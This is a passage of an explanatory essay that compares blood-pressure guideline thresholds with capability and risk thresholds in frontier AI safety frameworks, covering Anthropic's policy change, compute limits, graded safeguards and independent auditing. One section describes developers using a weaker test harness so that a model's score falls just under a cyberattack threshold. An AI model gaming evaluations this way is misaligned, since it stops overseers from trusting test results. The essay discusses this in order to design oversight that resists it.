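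Flacco, Minoia and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Blood Pressure Thresholds and Targets over Time*, traced the cutoffs through 32 guidelines. The World Health Organization defined high blood pressure as 160/95 in 1978. In 1993, it and the International Society of Hypertension lowered the definition to 140/90. In 2017, the main American guideline lowered its definition to 130/80, mostly because of SPRINT, a trial that compared intensive and standard treatment in high-risk adults.

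In SPRINT, systolic pressure averaged 121 with intensive treatment and 136 with standard treatment (Vijaykumar, 2026, *The “Lower Is Better” Debate in Hypertension Management*). The intensive group had fewer major cardiovascular events and deaths but more acute kidney injury and low blood pressure. The guideline moved the line to 130 because of evidence that lower pressure did these patients more good than harm, although nobody had found a sudden rise in risk at that point.

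European cardiologists looked at largely the same trials and kept the threshold at 140/90. *European Hypertension Guidelines* describes the evidence of benefit from treatment above that level as robust. Vijaykumar says the two groups chose differently because the Americans gave more weight to preventing heart disease across the population, and the Europeans gave more weight to side effects in frail patients. In terms of the formula, they disagree about the relative size of C1 and C2.

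American and European guidelines differ less on whom to treat than on what to call high blood pressure. Someone with a reading of 135/85 has high blood pressure in the United States and "elevated" pressure in Europe. Both guidelines recommend drugs if that person also has diabetes or a high enough ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease (7.5% in the American guideline, 10% in the European one), though the European guideline recommends three months of lifestyle changes first.

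The 2017 American change also increased diagnoses much more than recommended treatment. The share of American adults classed as having high blood pressure rose from 31.9% to 45.6%, but the share advised to take drugs for it rose only from 34.3% to 36.2%, according to estimates cited in *Potential impacts of the 2017 American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association high blood pressure guideline on Chinese adults*. A rewritten AI framework could likewise label many more models without changing the safeguards on most of them.

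Even this well-studied line depends on test conditions. SPRINT used automatic devices with no staff in the room, a method that can give systolic readings 5 to 10 points lower than an ordinary measurement. A doctor who applies SPRINT's target to ordinary readings may therefore treat patients more aggressively than the trial did.

AI developers have nothing like SPRINT, because nobody has randomly assigned stronger safeguards to similar models and counted the attacks that followed. The worst attacks are also too rare for such a trial to measure. Developers can measure some of C1, for example by checking how many harmless requests their filters block, but C2 is mostly a matter of judgment.

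### Limits on risk and computing power

Blood pressure alone is a poor guide to who will develop heart disease. *How Much Lowering of Blood Pressure Is Required to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* reports that blood pressure drugs help even some people with normal pressure, because other factors can put them at high risk. Similarly, a model's capability is only one cause of harm.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses setting limits on the risk itself. Other industries already do this. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. An AI limit might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a major cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

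A company could use such a limit to set a capability threshold. It would map the routes from capability to harm, with something like the expected-harm model discussed earlier, and look for the capability level at which the estimated risk exceeds the limit. Suppose the estimates for three levels of hacking skill are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.8 percentage points. With a limit of one point, the threshold belongs between the second and third levels. But if each estimate could be ten times too high or too low, the actual risk at any of the three levels could be above or below the limit.

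Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but not as the only basis, because the estimates are so unreliable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* also regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise for now. Rough risk estimates can still help a company check whether its biology threshold tolerates far more risk than its cyber threshold, because they express both risks in the same units.

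The acceptable level of harm also varies. According to Anterola and colleagues, laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people harmed or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Lawmakers have also set thresholds for training computation, which is much easier to measure. According to Koessler and colleagues, the EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, and their developers must evaluate the models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 9.6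 × 10^24 operations to train on 16 trillion tokens and 1.02 × 10^25 to train on 17 trillion, so the last trillion tokens would put it over the threshold.

A developer can make this calculation before training starts, which leaves time to prepare. But a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless, so Koessler and colleagues, like the Forum, would use computing power only to decide which models need closer testing.

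Anterola and colleagues want all companies to share a minimum threshold and a way of measuring it, but let each set a stricter one. Otherwise a company can adopt a weaker threshold and still claim to match its competitors. They think this is feasible for cyberattacks at about the level of OpenAI's "High", because Google DeepMind's threshold describes roughly the same harm. OpenAI's "Critical" has no equivalent at the other two companies. For biology, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to justify any number.

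### More than one line

A label turns a range of probabilities into a single yes or no, but safeguards can come in steps. Suppose that a missed crossing would do 100 units of harm and that a developer has three possible responses, each stricter than the last. The cutoff for each step is its added cost divided by the added harm it would prevent:

| Response | Added cost | Added harm prevented | Worth it above |
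|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor how people use the model | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Also restrict it to vetted users | 6 | 30 | 20% |
| Don't release it | 12 | 20 | 60% |

If the developer could only withhold the model or do nothing, the cutoff would be a probability of 19%, because withholding would sacrifice 19 units to prevent a loss of 100. The developer would then do nothing at 10%, although monitoring would be worthwhile, and withhold the model at 30%, although restricting access would be enough.

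British nuclear regulators use a graded system. They consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, a company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. Critics call that standard vague, and it does leave more to argue about than a single limit. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are a simpler graded system.

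A developer could also publish the probability. "High, 15% likely" or "High, 90% likely" would give readers much more information than "High", and a bank or a government could apply its own cutoff. The developer would still need a cutoff for its own decision because, as *Rational decision making in medicine* points out, evidence lies on a continuum but people either act or don't.

The main weakness of published probabilities is that outsiders could rarely check them, since nobody may ever learn whether a given model could have helped a novice build a weapon. Forecasts of observable results would be easier to judge. For example, a developer could state the chance that an outside team will get the model to take over a specific hardened network within six months.

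### Should the line stay where it is?

Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a threshold in advance prevents motivated reasoning, because a company that has already built a model has strong incentives to find its risk acceptable. A fixed threshold also lets outsiders check whether a model has crossed it, if the wording is precise enough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks that different evaluators with the same resources be able to agree on the answer.

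Many thresholds don't meet that standard. Stelling and colleagues gave an earlier version of Anthropic's policy 25% for defining its thresholds quantitatively. Only the upper AI research threshold had a fairly precise number, and the policy didn't say how the company would measure it. A company under pressure to release a model can interpret a phrase such as "significantly help" in its own favor.

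A company can change the safeguards required at a threshold without changing the threshold itself. OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns of "risk creep" when companies judge each model only by what it adds to the existing risk. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, the total rises by 63%, although each increase looks small. However, the Forum also notes that a company with a fixed standard could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards.

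The main objection to precise lines is that developers can tune a model or a test to them. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) gives the example of a threshold that a model crosses if it succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads through a network and causes damage. A developer whose model succeeds 11% of the time could get below the line by using a slightly worse harness. A risk limit has a similar weakness, since it gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

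A precise line can also be in the wrong place. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that thresholds will change repeatedly as society adapts to AI. If developers could never move a line, they would have to keep it even after better defenses had made the capability much less dangerous.

These objections are strongest when the same company sets the line, designs the test and can change both at any time. Exam boards announce the pass mark and keep the questions secret. An AI developer could similarly fix the threshold and the scoring rule in advance and let an outside evaluator choose the tasks. The developer could also apply any new wording only to models it hasn't started training, so that a revision can't move a finished model below the threshold.

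### Anthropic's change of approach

Anthropic says that tying safeguards to capability thresholds worked well for ASL-3, because making safeguards a launch requirement pushed its staff to build better filters. But the company had left the higher safety levels largely undefined, and when it looked at what they would require, it doubted that it could meet them alone. One obstacle was security against the most capable state hackers, which a RAND report described as "currently not possible". Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped.

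These problems and the zone of ambiguity in its test results led Anthropic to replace the fixed triggers in February 2026. It considered defining the higher levels so that they were easy to comply with, but decided this would defeat their purpose. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the regular Risk Reports described earlier and a public roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic calls these goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades itself on them.

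The argument for this change is that a promise nobody can keep gives false assurance. In a Risk Report, a developer can explain how a model's abilities, its safeguards and the likely attackers together affect the risk, and can state uncertainty that a label has no room for.

The argument against replacing labels with Risk Reports is that outsiders can no longer tell in advance which test result would stop a release. A company that misses a goal on its roadmap may be embarrassed, but it doesn't have to hold back a model. The difficulty of acting alone is a good reason for common rules, but it doesn't reduce the risk from a model with inadequate safeguards. Risk Reports describe uncertain evidence better than a label does, but they place a weaker constraint on the company that writes them.

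### Who should decide?

A developer bears much of C1 through delays and lost sales, while most of C2 falls on other people. With the earlier values of 1 for C1 and 19 for C2, the cutoff is 5%. A developer that gave a missed crossing only a tenth of its proper weight would wait until the probability reached 34%, even if it were honest about the test results. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable, because this means weighing harms to some people against benefits to others.

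Judging whether a model has crossed the line is a more technical job. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies that check their own work. They propose independent auditors with access to confidential information, including the insides of models, company records and interviews with staff. Audit findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, for example after a change to the model or the software around it.

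One proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the second is recommended as a near-term goal for leading developers. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible.

Anthropic's policy already requires outside review of its Risk Reports under some conditions, which its models didn't meet when it announced the policy. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, who must have no major conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues want stronger protections, including standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They also suggest a separate body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies.

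Independent auditors would face the same ambiguous evidence as developers. They would have to decide whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" hardened systems, and they would have to wait just as long for the results of slow laboratory trials. Brundage and colleagues also worry that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise and that there aren't enough qualified auditors. But an auditor whose income didn't depend on the developer would have less reason to decide doubtful cases in the developer's favor.
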